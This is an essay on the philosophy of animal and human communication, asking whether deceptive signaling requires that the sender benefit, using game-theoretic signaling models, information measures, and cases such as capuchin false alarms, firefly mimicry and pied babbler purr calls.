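# Whether deceptive signaling requires that the sender benefit

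## Signals, misinformation and honest mistakes

Deceptive signaling is communication that misleads its receiver by more than accident. Biologists report it throughout the living world. Subordinate tufted capuchin monkeys give antipredator calls when no predator is present, and get more of the food while the dominant monkeys are distracted. The Western hog-nosed snake is not venomous but behaves as though it were, and if this fails to deter a predator, it feigns death and gives off a smell of decay. The philosophers Artiga and Paternotte (2017) open *Deception* with these and several similar cases.

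Many misleading signals are not deceptive. A monkey that mistakes a swaying branch for an eagle and gives an alarm call misleads its group without deceiving it. A definition of deceptive signaling therefore needs a condition that includes the capuchin's ruse but excludes the monkey's mistake. Biologists and game theorists most often require that the sender benefit from the signal, but whether this requirement belongs in the definition is disputed. Most of the dispute is framed in terms of a simple model from game theory and a measure of information that the philosopher Brian Skyrms added to it.

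### The signaling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the model in his 1969 book *Convention*. It has two players, a sender and a receiver, and sets of states of the world, signals and acts. Nature picks a state with some probability. The sender observes the state and chooses a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each player has a payoff table that assigns a number to every combination of state and act. (If sending a signal takes effort or resources, the payoffs also depend on the signal.) A sender's strategy is a rule for choosing a signal in each state, and a receiver's strategy is a rule for choosing an act in response to each signal. Either rule may involve chance. The signals have no meaning beforehand, and any meaning they acquire comes from how the players use them.

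Lewis considered rational players with the same interests. In *Signals*, a draft of a book published in 2010, Skyrms (2008) replaced rational choice with evolution and trial-and-error learning. Under the replicator dynamics, the simplest evolutionary rule he uses, a strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the current average and shrinks when its payoff is below it. This process doesn't require a mind, which matters to Skyrms because he wants the theory to cover bacteria as well as people. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

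Lewis's two payoff tables were identical. Deception becomes a real possibility when the tables differ, as in this small game about alarm calls. The numbers are only illustrative, and each cell lists the caller's payoff first and the listener's second.

| | Listener flees | Listener keeps feeding |
|---|---|---|
| Predator near | 1, 0 | 0, −5 |
| No predator | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

When a predator is near, both birds do better if the listener flees. When no predator is near, the listener does better to keep eating, but the caller would rather have the food to itself.

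### Information and misinformation

For Skyrms a signal carries information about a state when it changes that state's probability. If *P(q)* is the probability of state *q* before any signal, and *P(q | m)* its probability given signal *m*, the information that *m* carries about *q* is

I(m, q) = log₂ [ P(q | m) / P(q) ]

A signal that doubles the probability of a state carries one bit of information about that state, and a signal that halves the probability carries minus one bit. A signal that is independent of the state leaves its probability unchanged and carries zero bits. If the signal rules the state out, the value is minus infinity.

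Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) point out in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that saying a signal "changes" the probability of a state does not imply that the signal causally influences the world. It means only that the probability of the state given the signal differs from its probability without it. That difference depends on how often the sender gives the signal in each state. Godfrey-Smith (2012) notes in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* that these frequencies reflect both the rule the sender follows and any flaws in its perception or in how it produces the signal.

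In Skyrms's sense, a signal carries misinformation if it changes probabilities in the wrong direction, meaning that *I(m, q)* is below zero for the actual state *q* or above zero for some state that is not actual. The first condition implies the second, but not the reverse. The implication holds because the probabilities add up to 1, so if the true state loses probability, some false state must gain it.

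Suppose a predator is near with probability 0.2, and the caller always gives the alarm call when one is near and 10% of the time when none is. The probability of a call is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the probability that no predator is near, given a call, is 0.08 / 0.28, or about 0.29. When no predator is near, a call therefore lowers the probability of the true state from 0.8 to 0.29, which is log₂(0.29 / 0.8), or about −1.5 bits. It also raises the probability of the false state from 0.2 to 0.71, or about +1.8 bits. The call is misinformation on both counts. The same call made when a predator is near changes the probabilities by the same amounts but is not misinformation.

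The listener is right to flee even though two calls in seven are false. Fleeing has a payoff of 0, while continuing to feed after a call averages 0.71 × (−5) + 0.29 × 2, or about −3. With these payoffs, a listener should keep heeding the call until the caller raises false alarms in more than 62.5% of safe moments, so a dishonest caller can deceive it often. *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter by Skyrms in the same book, makes the general point that ignoring predators can be a mistake even when they are rare.

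The example so far doesn't specify why the caller calls when there is no hawk. It may be a nervous bird that mistakes one shadow in ten for a hawk. Or it may have sharp eyes and call whenever the others have found something worth eating, which happens a tenth of the time. The result is −1.5 bits in both cases, because the formula depends only on how often the bird calls in each state, and the two birds call equally often. Any mixture of the two causes that kept the same call rate would also give −1.5 bits.

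The size of the number doesn't distinguish deception from honest mistakes either. If the caller raises a false alarm in only 1% of safe moments, a call in safety lowers the probability of safety from 0.8 to about 0.04, or −4.4 bits. At a rate of 30%, the probability falls only to 0.55, or about −0.6 bits. A careful caller's rare mistake thus carries several times as much misinformation as a cheat's routine false alarm, because listeners have more reason to believe the careful caller.

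### Misinformation without a conflict of interest

Misinformation can arise even when sender and receiver have identical payoffs. Shea and colleagues describe such a game, with three equally probable states and only two signals. The best the players can do is use one signal for both state 1 and state 2. When the sender gives that signal in state 1, it raises the probability of state 2 from one third to one half. State 2 is not actual, so by Skyrms's criterion the signal carries about 0.6 bits of misinformation. The misinformation arises because there are fewer signals than states, and neither player is exploiting the other.

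Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, see this sort of result as a fault in the criterion. They imagine a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you look under the third, which is empty. Your probabilities for the other two cups each rise from a third to a half, so you now give more credence to a cup that does not hold the ball, even though you have learned something. They propose counting a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Theorists disagree about the best measure of accuracy, but Fallis and Lewis note that, by every measure on offer, your probabilities are more accurate after the look than before. The call in safety is also misleading on their stricter test, since in a game with two states any probability lost by the true state goes to the only false one.

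The two tests give different answers on the best-known case in this literature. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of females of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt 2009) studies this case, which James Lloyd had investigated earlier. An online essay, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, gives invented figures for an imaginary pair of species. A patch of forest holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing. At first only mates flash, so a male who sees a flash can rule out a predator. The first predator to copy the signal therefore lowers the male's probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0 when one is actually there, and nobody disputes that this misleads him.

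Suppose the males adapt, so that their responses reflect who really flashes. A flash now means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3, and it has doubled both probabilities. Skyrms can still call the predator's flash misinformation, because it raises the probability of a mate who is not there. Fallis and Lewis cannot call it misleading, because it only rules out an empty patch. They accept that such a flash, at equilibrium, is sneaky but not deceptive, which many readers will find hard to believe. This disagreement is about what happens to the receiver, so it does not help distinguish the nervous bird from the greedy one.

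### The error condition and the trouble with intention

The alarm call alone gives no way to tell the two birds apart. Artiga and Paternotte hold that any definition of deception must distinguish it from error, a requirement they call the error condition and regard as uncontroversial. Fallis and Lewis similarly ask for a non-arbitrary criterion that excludes mistakes and mere accidents. Probabilities alone cannot supply this criterion, so the definition must also include something about the sender.

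In the traditional philosophical analysis of deception between people, one person deceives another by intentionally causing her to have a false belief. This correctly excludes honest mistakes. Someone who mistakes steam for smoke and shouts "fire" causes a false belief, but he does not intend the belief to be false.

Requiring an intention to deceive does not work for fireflies. To intend that a male hold a false belief, a *Photuris* female would need some grasp of what males believe, and there is no good reason to think she has any. Artiga and Paternotte argue that an account modeled on human deception fails the error condition if it leaves out intention, but excludes the fireflies if it requires it, and almost everyone wants to include them. They add that most writers on human deception choose to exclude the fireflies. Monkeys pose a further problem, because it can be hard to establish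 whether a primate's false call is intentional, so a definition that required intention would leave many cases undecided.

### Two definitions with a benefit clause

Biologists generally avoid this problem by looking at the sender's interests instead of its intentions, and Skyrms does the same in his 2010 book. In a passage that Fallis and Lewis quote, he counts misinformation as deception if the sender sends it "systematically" and it "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". His definition therefore adds three requirements to misinformation: regularity, a gain for the sender (the benefit clause) and a loss for the receiver.

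Skyrms does not say there what baseline the gain is measured against. The usual reconstruction, which Artiga and Paternotte take from the philosopher Gregory McWhirter, compares each player's payoff with what that player would have got if the receiver had known the true state and acted on it. In the alarm game, a listener who knew it was safe would go on feeding, and both birds would get 2. After a false call the listener flees, and the caller gets 3 while the listener gets 0. A caller that does this systematically counts as deceiving.

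A nervous bird that mistakes a shadow for a hawk flees with the others, so it does not get the payoff of 3 for having the food to itself. Strictly, the game cannot represent this, because its payoffs depend only on the state and on what the listener does. A modeler would have to enlarge the states to include what the caller saw. The benefit clause would then give the answer one would hope for in this example, that the call is not deceptive. A startled bird that came back early and found the food unguarded would be an awkward case, because it would benefit from an honest mistake.

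The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki gave the other standard definition in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005). They wanted it to cover behavior that has "the effects of deception without necessarily having the cognitive underpinnings" that we would look for in people (quoted in Artiga and Paternotte). On their view, a sender deceives when it misleads a receiver with a signal and benefits from the receiver's mistake. Like Skyrms, they require the sender to benefit, but they do not require the receiver to lose.

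Critics of Skyrms tend to keep the requirement that the sender benefit too. Shea and colleagues, who deny that his leading example is deception at all, still define deception as a message with false content that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Fallis and Lewis think that he measures the benefit wrongly but is right to require one, because selection or learning will tend to repeat a signal that benefits its sender, so it is no accident that the signal misleads the receiver. Artiga and Paternotte grant that harms and benefits can separate deception from error, but they would drop the requirement because they think it also excludes real cases of deception. They would look instead at whether the deceiver's behavior has the function of misinforming.

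## The case for requiring the sender to benefit

Fallis and Lewis give the fullest defense of the benefit clause, in the same paper where they reject Skyrms's way of applying it. In the traditional analysis, the receiver's false belief is no accident because the deceiver intended it. A definition that drops intention in order to include fireflies needs another way to explain this.

The sender's benefit can explain why a misleading signal recurs. If a sender benefits when its signal misleads, it may leave more offspring that use the signal, or it may learn to repeat the signal because it worked before, so the receiver's error is not a coincidence. This account makes no assumptions about the sender's mind, and it also covers most human deception, since people usually mislead others for their own gain. Fallis and Lewis grant that it may miss some human lies that don't benefit the liar, and they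 count a gain to the sender's genes, through its relatives, as a benefit to the sender.

They also admit that it is odd for a definition to do this, since ideally one could say what a phenomenon is without saying why it occurs. But on their view, a deceptive signal differs from a merely misleading one only in that there is some explanation for why the sender sends the deceptive one, so the definition has to mention that explanation.

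Krstić (2024), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, prefers another definition but restates the argument with the requirement that the sender benefit systematically. His example is a low-ranking male monkey that gives a leopard alarm when a strange male tries to join the group. The other monkeys run up the trees and the stranger stays out. Krstić holds that if the monkey calls because he has mistaken a bush for a leopard, the benefit condition fails and the call is not deceptive. But a single mistaken call can still benefit the monkey. If he makes the mistake just as the rival approaches, he is honestly afraid, yet he gains exactly what he would have gained by lying. Only the word "systematically" excludes this call, so a lot depends on what it means.

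### Why harm to the receiver is no substitute

Unlike benefit to the sender, harm to the receiver cannot explain why a deceptive signal is sent. Fallis (2015) made this point first, in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, and Fallis and Lewis repeat it. A listener that flees from a false alarm loses a meal, but its loss does not explain why the caller called. If anything, the loss makes false calls less effective, because listeners that lose by heeding them come under pressure to ignore them. Requiring harm would also exclude the lies people tell for someone else's good, to spare them embarrassment or upsetting news. Even Skyrms, whose definition requires harm, did not think the requirement mattered much.

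Artiga and Paternotte add a case from Arnhem Zoo. A chimpanzee called Yeroen hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking again, most people would call it deception without first working out whether holding back lost Nikkie an easy rise in rank or spared him a pointless fight.

A definition that mentions only the receiver's loss has a worse problem, which McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, uses to argue for the benefit clause. The biologists Michael Lachmann and Carl Bergstrom had proposed in 2004 that a message is deceptive if its information has negative value, where the value depends on the receiver's interests. McWhirter objects that errors which hurt their own sender would then count as deception. The nervous bird of the alarm game is such a sender.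 Its false alarm costs its neighbors the payoff of 2 that they would each have had by staying, and costs the bird its own meal as well. If only the listeners' loss matters, the bird has deceived them at the cost of its dinner. McWhirter concludes that a definition of deception must take account of the sender's interests. (Artiga and Paternotte, who report the argument, agree that such errors have to be excluded but think that something other than interests can exclude them.)

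Zack Davis makes the most general case for requiring the sender to benefit in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*. He asks why it isn't enough that a signal moved the receiver's probabilities the wrong way, and answers that the concept should pick out signals that some process has optimized for causing wrong predictions, rather than signals that happen to mislead on a particular occasion. He uses "reward" in a purely mechanical sense, in which behavior that is rewarded more happens more often, whether or not anyone enjoys the reward. One reader of the essay suggested that a receiver should ask "what sort of optimization system is working against me?"

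The two birds in the alarm game show why it matters to a listener whether the sender benefits. Their calls carry the same misinformation, but the greedy bird gets 3 for a false alarm and 2 for keeping quiet. Birds that cheat more often therefore do better, and the rate of false alarms rises for as long as listeners heed them. The nervous bird's rate has no such pressure to rise, because a bird that flees needlessly loses food. A listener can therefore learn the nervous bird's error rate once and rely on it, while its estimate for the greedy bird soon goes out of date.

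### A gain that selection works against

All these arguments depend on a benefit that leads the sender, or others like it, to send the signal again. Fallis and Lewis think Skyrms's test, which uses a fully informed receiver as its baseline, measures something other than this kind of benefit. They construct an example, Game 2, to show that a sender can pass the test by accident.

The game can be illustrated with an imaginary species whose females are either terrestrial or amphibious, in equal numbers. A male cannot see which type a female is. He receives a signal from her and then chooses where to mate. The female's payoff comes first in each cell.

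| | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial female | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious female | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Males and terrestrial females have no conflict of interest, since land is among the best places for both. Males and amphibious females do have one, because the male would like to take the female to the water, where she gets nothing, and she would much rather go to the beach.

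Fallis and Lewis then suppose that the females send three signals with the frequencies below, a pattern they call Signaling System 2.1. The males respond as well as they can to those frequencies.

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often terrestrial females send it | 3/4 | never | 1/4 |
| How often amphibious females send it | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Chance that its sender is amphibious | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
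| The male's best response | land | water | beach |
| What an amphibious female gets by sending it | 4 | 0 | 12 |

When an amphibious female sends signal 1, the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because terrestrial females send this signal twice as often. The signal misleads him by any measure. He takes her to land because his expected payoff there is 2/3 × 10, or about 6.7, and the beach would give him a certain 6. She gets 4 and he gets nothing. If he had known her type, he would have chosen the water, where she would have got 0 and he would have got 10. She gains from the signal and he loses, so it is deceptive by Skyrms's test.

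The replicator dynamics apply to single signals as well as to whole strategies. Skyrms pictures an urn for each state, filled with balls whose colors stand for signals. On each play the sender draws a ball from the urn for the actual state and sends the matching signal. The number of balls of that color then goes up or down depending on how the signal's payoff compares with the average in that state.

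The average payoff of an amphibious female in System 2.1 is 3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12 = 4.5. Signal 1 yields only 4, so its share shrinks. Signal 3 yields 12 and misleads nobody, because both types send it equally often. Skyrms's test can explain why an amphibious female would prefer signal 1 to signal 2, which reveals her type, but not why she sends signal 1 at all when signal 3 is available. Nothing in the game rules out that she sends signal 1 by mistake, in which case the male's error is an accident.

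This verdict assumes that the males' responses are fixed. Suppose instead that the males adapt too, and that terrestrial females go on sending signal 3 a quarter of the time while amphibious females come to send it more than 3/8 of the time. A male who receives it then does better in the water than at the beach, so an amphibious female who sends it gets 0. Signal 1, with its payoff of 4, is now her best option, and it starts to spread. Eventually so many amphibious females send it that the males respond by going to the beach. In the end every female sends it all the time, and it carries no information. Fallis and Lewis say that any selection for signal 1 would wash out in the long run. On this path it does, but for a time the signal both misleads and spreads, so whether it is an accident can depend on when one looks.

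### A loss that selection favors

Skyrms's test can also wrongly exclude a misleading signal that selection promotes. Game 3 of Fallis and Lewis has three equally common types of female, and this time the sexes mostly want the same thing. The places can be thought of as land, shore and water.

| | Land | Shore | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial female | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Amphibious female | 5, 0 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
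| Aquatic female | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

If every female could reveal her type, everyone would get a payoff of 10. But the females have only two signals so far. Terrestrial females send signal 1, and amphibious and aquatic females both send signal 2. A male who receives signal 2 does best to choose the water, where his expected payoff is 6, compared with 5 at the shore. This suits the aquatic females but leaves the amphibious ones with 2.

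If an amphibious female sends signal 1, the male mistakes her for terrestrial and takes her to land, where she gets 5 and he gets nothing. In Signaling System 3.2, amphibious females do this 2/7 of the time. Their average payoff is 5/7 × 2 + 2/7 × 5, or about 2.9. Signal 1's payoff of 5 is well above that average, so the signal spreads. In a simple version of the rule, where a signal's new share is its old share times its payoff divided by the average payoff, signal 1 rises from 2/7 to a half in one generation and to about 71% in the next.

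Signal 1 also misleads the male, even though it correctly rules out the aquatic type. He starts with a probability of 1/3 for each type. After signal 1, he gives 7/9 to terrestrial and 2/9 to amphibious, the true type. Fallis and Lewis compare both sets of probabilities with an intermediate case, 2/3 for terrestrial and 1/3 for amphibious. This case leaves the probability of the true type unchanged but gives all the rest to one false type, and no measure that theorists have proposed counts that as an improvement. The male's actual probabilities after the signal are worse still, because they move more probability from the true type to a false one.

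By Skyrms's test, however, this female has not benefited, because if the male had known her type he would have chosen the shore and she would have got 10 instead of 5. Fallis and Lewis conclude that his definition is too narrow as well as too broad. They count her signal as deceptive because no signal she could send would give her a higher payoff. A newly invented one would mean nothing to the male, who would choose the water and leave her with 2. Selection can respond to the difference between 5 and 2, but not to the payoff of 10, which requires a kind of disclosure that the species has not yet evolved.

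Fallis and Lewis define deception as benefiting from misleading the receiver, and it isn't clear that the amphibious female in this example does more than benefit from a signal that misleads the male for a time. Once amphibious females send signal 1 more than half the time, a male who receives it assigns the true type a probability above the 1/3 he started with. When they always send it, he assigns 1/2 to each of two types, and by Fallis and Lewis's standard the signal no longer misleads him at all. But land is still a best response for him, tied with the shore, and the female still gets 5. She benefits because the male goes to land, and she benefits equally whether or not the signal misleads him. A greedy bird's false alarm is different, because it lowers the listener's probability of the true state for as long as it works.

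### Four readings of "benefit"

Fallis and Lewis concede that a sender can benefit in several ways, which do not always coincide, and they do not give necessary and sufficient conditions for a misleading signal to be non-accidental. Four senses of benefit matter most. The sender may gain on one occasion, which is Skyrms's test. Its signal may yield a higher payoff than the average in that state. The signal may be part of an equilibrium. Or the sender's whole strategy may yield a higher payoff than some other strategy. The table applies these four senses to four misleading signals and includes payoffs where the games specify them.

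| | Gain on one occasion | Gain over the average | Equilibrium | Gain for the whole strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest false alarm that happens to clear the food | yes (3 against 2) | no, if such alarms usually cost the caller its meal | no | no, for the same reason |
| Greedy bird's false alarm, in 10% of safe moments | yes (3 against 2) | yes (3 against 2.1) | no | yes, against honest calling (1.88 against 1.8) |
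| Signal 1 from an amphibious female, System 2.1 | yes (4 against 0) | no (4 against 4.5) | no | yes against full disclosure (8.3 against 6), no against silence (12) |
| Signal 1 from an amphibious female, System 3.2 | no (5 against 10) | yes (5 against 2.9) | no | yes, against never sending it (7.6 against 7.3) |

A definition that requires only a gain on one occasion fails the error condition, which requires a definition to exclude honest mistakes. The frightened monkey whose rival turned up at the right moment gains in this sense. Adding that the sender must send the signal regularly does not help much. In System 2.1, an amphibious female sends signal 1 in three cases out of eight and gains by Skyrms's test each time, even as selection eliminates the signal. "Systematically" has to mean that the gains sustain the signal, which a gain on one occasion cannot establish.

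Gain over the average best fits the reason for having the clause, because the replicator dynamics make a signal more common exactly when sending it brings such a gain. It excludes the lucky mistake and signal 1 in System 2.1, and includes the greedy bird. But suppose that jumpy birds regularly returned to the food before anyone else, and so ate better than steady ones. Selection would then favor jumpiness because of the false alarms it produces. Every caller would be honestly afraid, yet a defender of the clause would have to say that the calls deceive. Some readers will dislike that conclusion, but it seems to me the right one for a defender to draw, because the listeners' errors would no longer be an accident, whatever the caller felt.

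A more serious problem is that a signal's payoff can exceed the average only while the signal is spreading. When the replicator dynamics come to rest, all the signals still in use in a given state have the same payoff, so none is above average. If every *Photuris* female imitates *Photinus* flashes, imitation yields the average payoff for *Photuris* females. Taken literally, this reading would count a mimic as a deceiver only until mimicry had spread through the whole population. To include established mimics, one has to compare their payoff with that of the behavior mimicry displaced, which means looking at how the signal evolved.

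Equilibrium fills part of this gap. If no sender could do better by changing its signal, that explains well why the signal persists. But many clear cases of deception never reach equilibrium. In the alarm game, listeners do not heed the call in any equilibrium. If they did, the caller would do best to call all the time, and the call would carry no information. Since a predator is near only a fifth of the time, the listeners would then do better to keep feeding, so the greedy bird can deceive only a population that has not yet adapted to it. For this reason, Fallis and Lewis do not require equilibrium, and they cite Skyrms's remark that "a lot of life is lived out of equilibrium".

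A sender at equilibrium may also mislead by accident. Equilibrium requires only that the sender could not do better, so another signal might do equally well. In the game Fallis and Lewis use as their example of deception at equilibrium, the sender gets the maximum payoff of 10 from either of two signals, one of which misleads. A sender that confused the two would do just as well, so selection would neither remove its mistakes nor favor them. Equilibrium meets the error condition only in the stricter case where the sender would do worse by not misleading.

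A signal has no meaning on its own, so it is natural to ask whether the whole pattern of signaling benefits the senders. Signal 1 misleads the male in Game 2 only because terrestrial females send it more often than amphibious ones. If all the females always sent it, he would learn nothing from it. In System 2.1 the females average 8.3. If they previously revealed their types, they averaged 6 and had reason to change. If they previously all sent the same signal, the males took them to the beach every time and they averaged 12, so the change was a mistake. Their current signals are the same in both histories. Fallis and Lewis accept that signal 1 could be deception given the first history, but deny that Skyrms's test can distinguish the two cases.

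If we compare whole strategies, we can also blame a misleading signal for an unrelated error. Fallis and Lewis describe another strategy for Game 2, in which amphibious females send signal 1 half the time, terrestrial females send it four times out of five, and both send signal 2 otherwise. This averages 5.8, slightly less than the 6 for full disclosure, although signal 1 still passes Skyrms's test when an amphibious female sends it. They find this strange. The loss comes from the terrestrial females, who get 0 instead of 12 each time they send signal 2. If they stopped sending it, the average would be 7, and the amphibious females' misleading signal would account for all of the gain over full disclosure. Gain for the whole strategy therefore meets the error condition only when we compare it with the strategy the senders actually gave up and the two strategies differ in the misleading signal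 alone.

Even the best of these readings has trouble with the first time a signal misleads. A payoff above the average explains why there will be more senders in the future, but not why the current ones send the signal. Artiga and Paternotte press this point against McWhirter with a thought experiment in which a sudden mutation makes part of a population misuse an existing signal all at once. The misuse may benefit them and then spread, but it did not arise because of that benefit, and Artiga and Paternotte call it something like a collective error. Davis, by contrast, counts the flash of the first predatory firefly to copy a mating signal as deceptive, because its success ensures that the trick will recur, "even if the first time was an accident". But if the benefit clause is meant to exclude accidents, that concession counts against him. The benefit explains only the later flashes, which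 come from females that exist because earlier flashes worked. Even gain over the average therefore meets the error condition only after selection has had at least one generation to act.

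## Misleading signals that cost the sender or bring it nothing

The benefit clause fails if a sender can deceive at a loss to itself, which Artiga and Paternotte think is possible. They sort deception into four patterns by who gains and who loses, adapting a scheme for human lies from *White Lies*, by the economists Erat and Gneezy (2012).

| Pattern | Sender | Receiver | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
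| Selfish | gains | loses | selfish black lie |
| Mutualistic | gains | gains | Pareto white lie |
| Altruistic | loses | gains | altruistic white lie |
| Spiteful | loses | loses | spiteful black lie |

The benefit clause admits selfish and mutualistic deception and excludes altruistic and spiteful deception. Skyrms's definition, which also requires the receiver to lose, admits only the selfish kind. A mutualistic case therefore counts against requiring harm to the receiver, but not against the benefit clause. Of the four kinds, only altruistic or spiteful cases could refute that clause. The scheme also has no row for a sender that neither gains nor loses by misleading, though Fallis and Lewis's main example of deception involves such a sender.

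### Lies that cost the liar

The clearest cases involve people. As an example of spite, Artiga and Paternotte describe someone who spreads a damaging rumor he knows to be false and may get a reputation as a gossip. Their extreme example of altruism is the film *Love Me No More*, whose hero hides that he is dying and behaves obnoxiously to his family and friends so that his death will hurt them less.

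Erat and Gneezy tested whether people will lie for someone else's benefit when money is at stake. Vanberg describes one version of their game in *Who never tells a lie?* Each of 102 senders learned that a die had come up 2. The sender chose a message of the form "The number rolled was X", and the receiver, who had not seen the die, read the message and picked a number from 1 to 6. If the receiver picked 2, both players got $20; otherwise, both got $30. Only the sender knew this rule, and the experimenters paid one participant in twenty. Both players did better if the receiver believed a false message, which makes such a message a Pareto white lie. In this version, 65% of senders sent a false message.

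An altruistic lie in this setting costs the sender a little money and brings the receiver a lot more. Erat and Gneezy report that a "nonnegligible fraction" of their participants were willing to tell one. Whether this is direct evidence of deception at a cost to the deceiver depends on what the senders expected the receivers to do.

Vanberg repeated the Pareto version in Heidelberg with 106 senders and then asked them about their expectations. Thirty-two told the truth, about the same share as in the original. But 24 of those 32 expected the receiver to pick a number other than the one in the message, and 19 of the 24 said they had been trying to get the most money. These 19 told the truth hoping the receiver would not believe it. Vanberg did not pay senders for accurate answers to the questionnaire, and so treats the results as suggestive only.

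The same problem affects the altruistic version, where the sender earns slightly more if the receiver guesses right. Suppose a selfish sender expects the receiver to avoid whatever number the message names. Naming the true number would guarantee a wrong guess, while naming a false one would leave the receiver a one-in-five chance of guessing right. A selfish sender should therefore lie whenever he thinks the chance of being believed is below one in six, and in Vanberg's replication 56 of the 106 senders expected disbelief. Some false messages that look like sacrifices may be attempts to earn the extra money. A generous sender who expected disbelief would tell the truth. The share of false messages could therefore overstate or understate the share of costly lies.

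People almost certainly sometimes lie for another person's sake to their own disadvantage, and a single such lie would refute the claim that all deception must benefit the sender. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, mentions a student who asks whether their essay is the worst in the class and a teacher who falsely says no. But Birch notes that people sometimes tell such lies only to spare themselves an awkward conversation, in which case the liar does benefit.

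### Invented animals

Artiga and Paternotte could not find a real animal case of mutualistic, altruistic or spiteful deception, so they invented one of each. Their mutualistic case is based on a real parasite, a fluke that makes its ant host climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow will eat it. They imagine organisms that carry dead ants to the same place, multiply inside the cow and help its digestion in return. The cow benefits from eating the ant, although the ant itself has no food value. Cows graze on grass and don't look for ants, so it is unclear what this cow is mistaken about. In any case, the organisms benefit, so the example satisfies the benefit clause.

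The altruistic case is a better test. In this case, some members of a species acquire a mutation that lets them detect an elusive predator that the others miss. They warn the group with the species' existing alarm call for a different predator. The group flees in a way suited to that other predator, which is not ideal but is better than anything else it would have done. The call also makes the caller easier for the elusive predator to find. Artiga and Paternotte hold that the caller falsely indicates the other predator, harming itself and benefiting the group.

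They anticipate the objection that the call now just means "one predator or the other". They answer that the group's way of fleeing still fits only the old predator, and that a single signal for two states that require different acts is misinformation by Skyrms's criterion. The result of Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test changes over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hawk is near a tenth of the time, the elusive predator another tenth, and neither the rest of the time. The group always calls for hawks, and at first the few mutants call on one in twenty of the elusive predator's visits. Given a call, the probability of a hawk is then about 0.95 and that of the elusive predator about 0.05. When the elusive predator is there, the call has halved the probability of the true state, so by this test it misleads.

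As the mutation spreads, the group calls during more of the elusive predator's visits. Once it calls during more than one in nine of them, a call raises the probability that this predator is near above the original one in ten. If the group calls every time, the probability is one half, and the call correctly indicates that a predator is near but not which one. Birch does not want to count such signals as deceptive, since a sender with too few signals may be informing its receivers as well as it can. So if the reused call is ever deceptive, it is deceptive when the group seldom uses it for the elusive predator.

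Artiga and Paternotte base their spiteful case on red fire ants, whose workers sometimes kill queens that lack a particular gene the workers carry. They imagine an ant that gets others to kill a queen by marking her with the pheromone that normally identifies an intruder. The other workers lose a queen they are related to. The ant that marks her is also harmed, perhaps because some of the pheromone leaks onto its own body.

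Artiga and Paternotte say that imaginary cases are enough for their purpose, because we want to call these traits deceptive just as we want to call white lies lies. This is fair if a definition is meant to capture an ordinary concept, because it must then be right about possible cases as well as actual ones. Birch doesn't think biologists should try to capture the ordinary concept. "Altruism" and "spite" already have technical senses in biology that differ from everyday use, and "deception" can have one too. He judges a technical term by how well it guides research, so an exception matters if it is real or at least plausible. He still sides with Artiga and Paternotte against the benefit clause, because a definition that excludes altruistic deception in advance gives biologists a reason not to look for it.

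### The purr call of the pied babbler

Birch found one animal example that persuaded him. It involves the southern pied babbler, a southern African bird that lives in family groups. Adults give a "purr" call when they feed nestlings, and by 14 days old the nestlings have learned to associate the call with food and beg when they hear it. Hungry nestlings are more likely to beg in response than recently fed ones. In a later experiment, reported in Science News' *Purring birds teach their chicks to beg*, researchers played extra purrs to some broods at mealtimes and to others when there was no food in sight. After two days, the mealtime broods begged readily at the sound, ahead of others their age, while the broods that had heard the extra purrs without food hardly responded.

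Once the young have left the nest, adults also purr when they have no food, both when moving between foraging sites and in the minutes after an alarm call. The fledglings come toward the purring adult, which after an alarm takes them away from where the predator appeared. Raihani and Ridley (2007), in *Adult vocalizations during provisioning*, played the young recordings of purrs given with and without food, and the young responded to both in the same way. Fledglings that approached an adult purring without food benefited, although they got nothing to eat.

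Raihani and Ridley think the identical responses suggest that the young expected food both times. If so, the purr after an alarm misleads them. But fledglings would also respond identically if they had come to treat the purr as a general summons, which is not false when the adult has no food. The effect of hunger would be evidence against this reading if it held for fledglings responding to purrs without food, but Birch cites it for nestlings.

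The larger gap in the evidence is whether the call harms the caller. A bird that purrs after an alarm may draw the predator's attention to itself, and Birch thinks that even a small risk of this would probably make the call harmful to the caller on balance. But he accepts that the evidence does not establish a reduction in the caller's lifetime reproduction. The closest thing to a measurement is in the Science News report, which says that researchers found no benefit to the adults from purring at meals, and that the adults that purred and fluttered their wings most were the most likely to have lost weight by the time the young left the nest. A temporary loss of weight need not mean fewer offspring over a lifetime. The birds that purred most may also have brought the most food, which could explain the weight loss by itself. These were also mealtime purrs, which don't mislead anyone.

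A cost to a parent would not settle the matter either, because a parent that saves its own fledgling adds to its own reproductive success, and biologists do not normally count that as altruism. Only a caller that was not the fledgling's parent could be an altruist, so researchers would have to measure the lifetime costs to those callers. For now, the purr call is at most a misleading signal that benefits its receiver. That makes it evidence against requiring that deception harm the receiver, but the benefit clause does not require harm.

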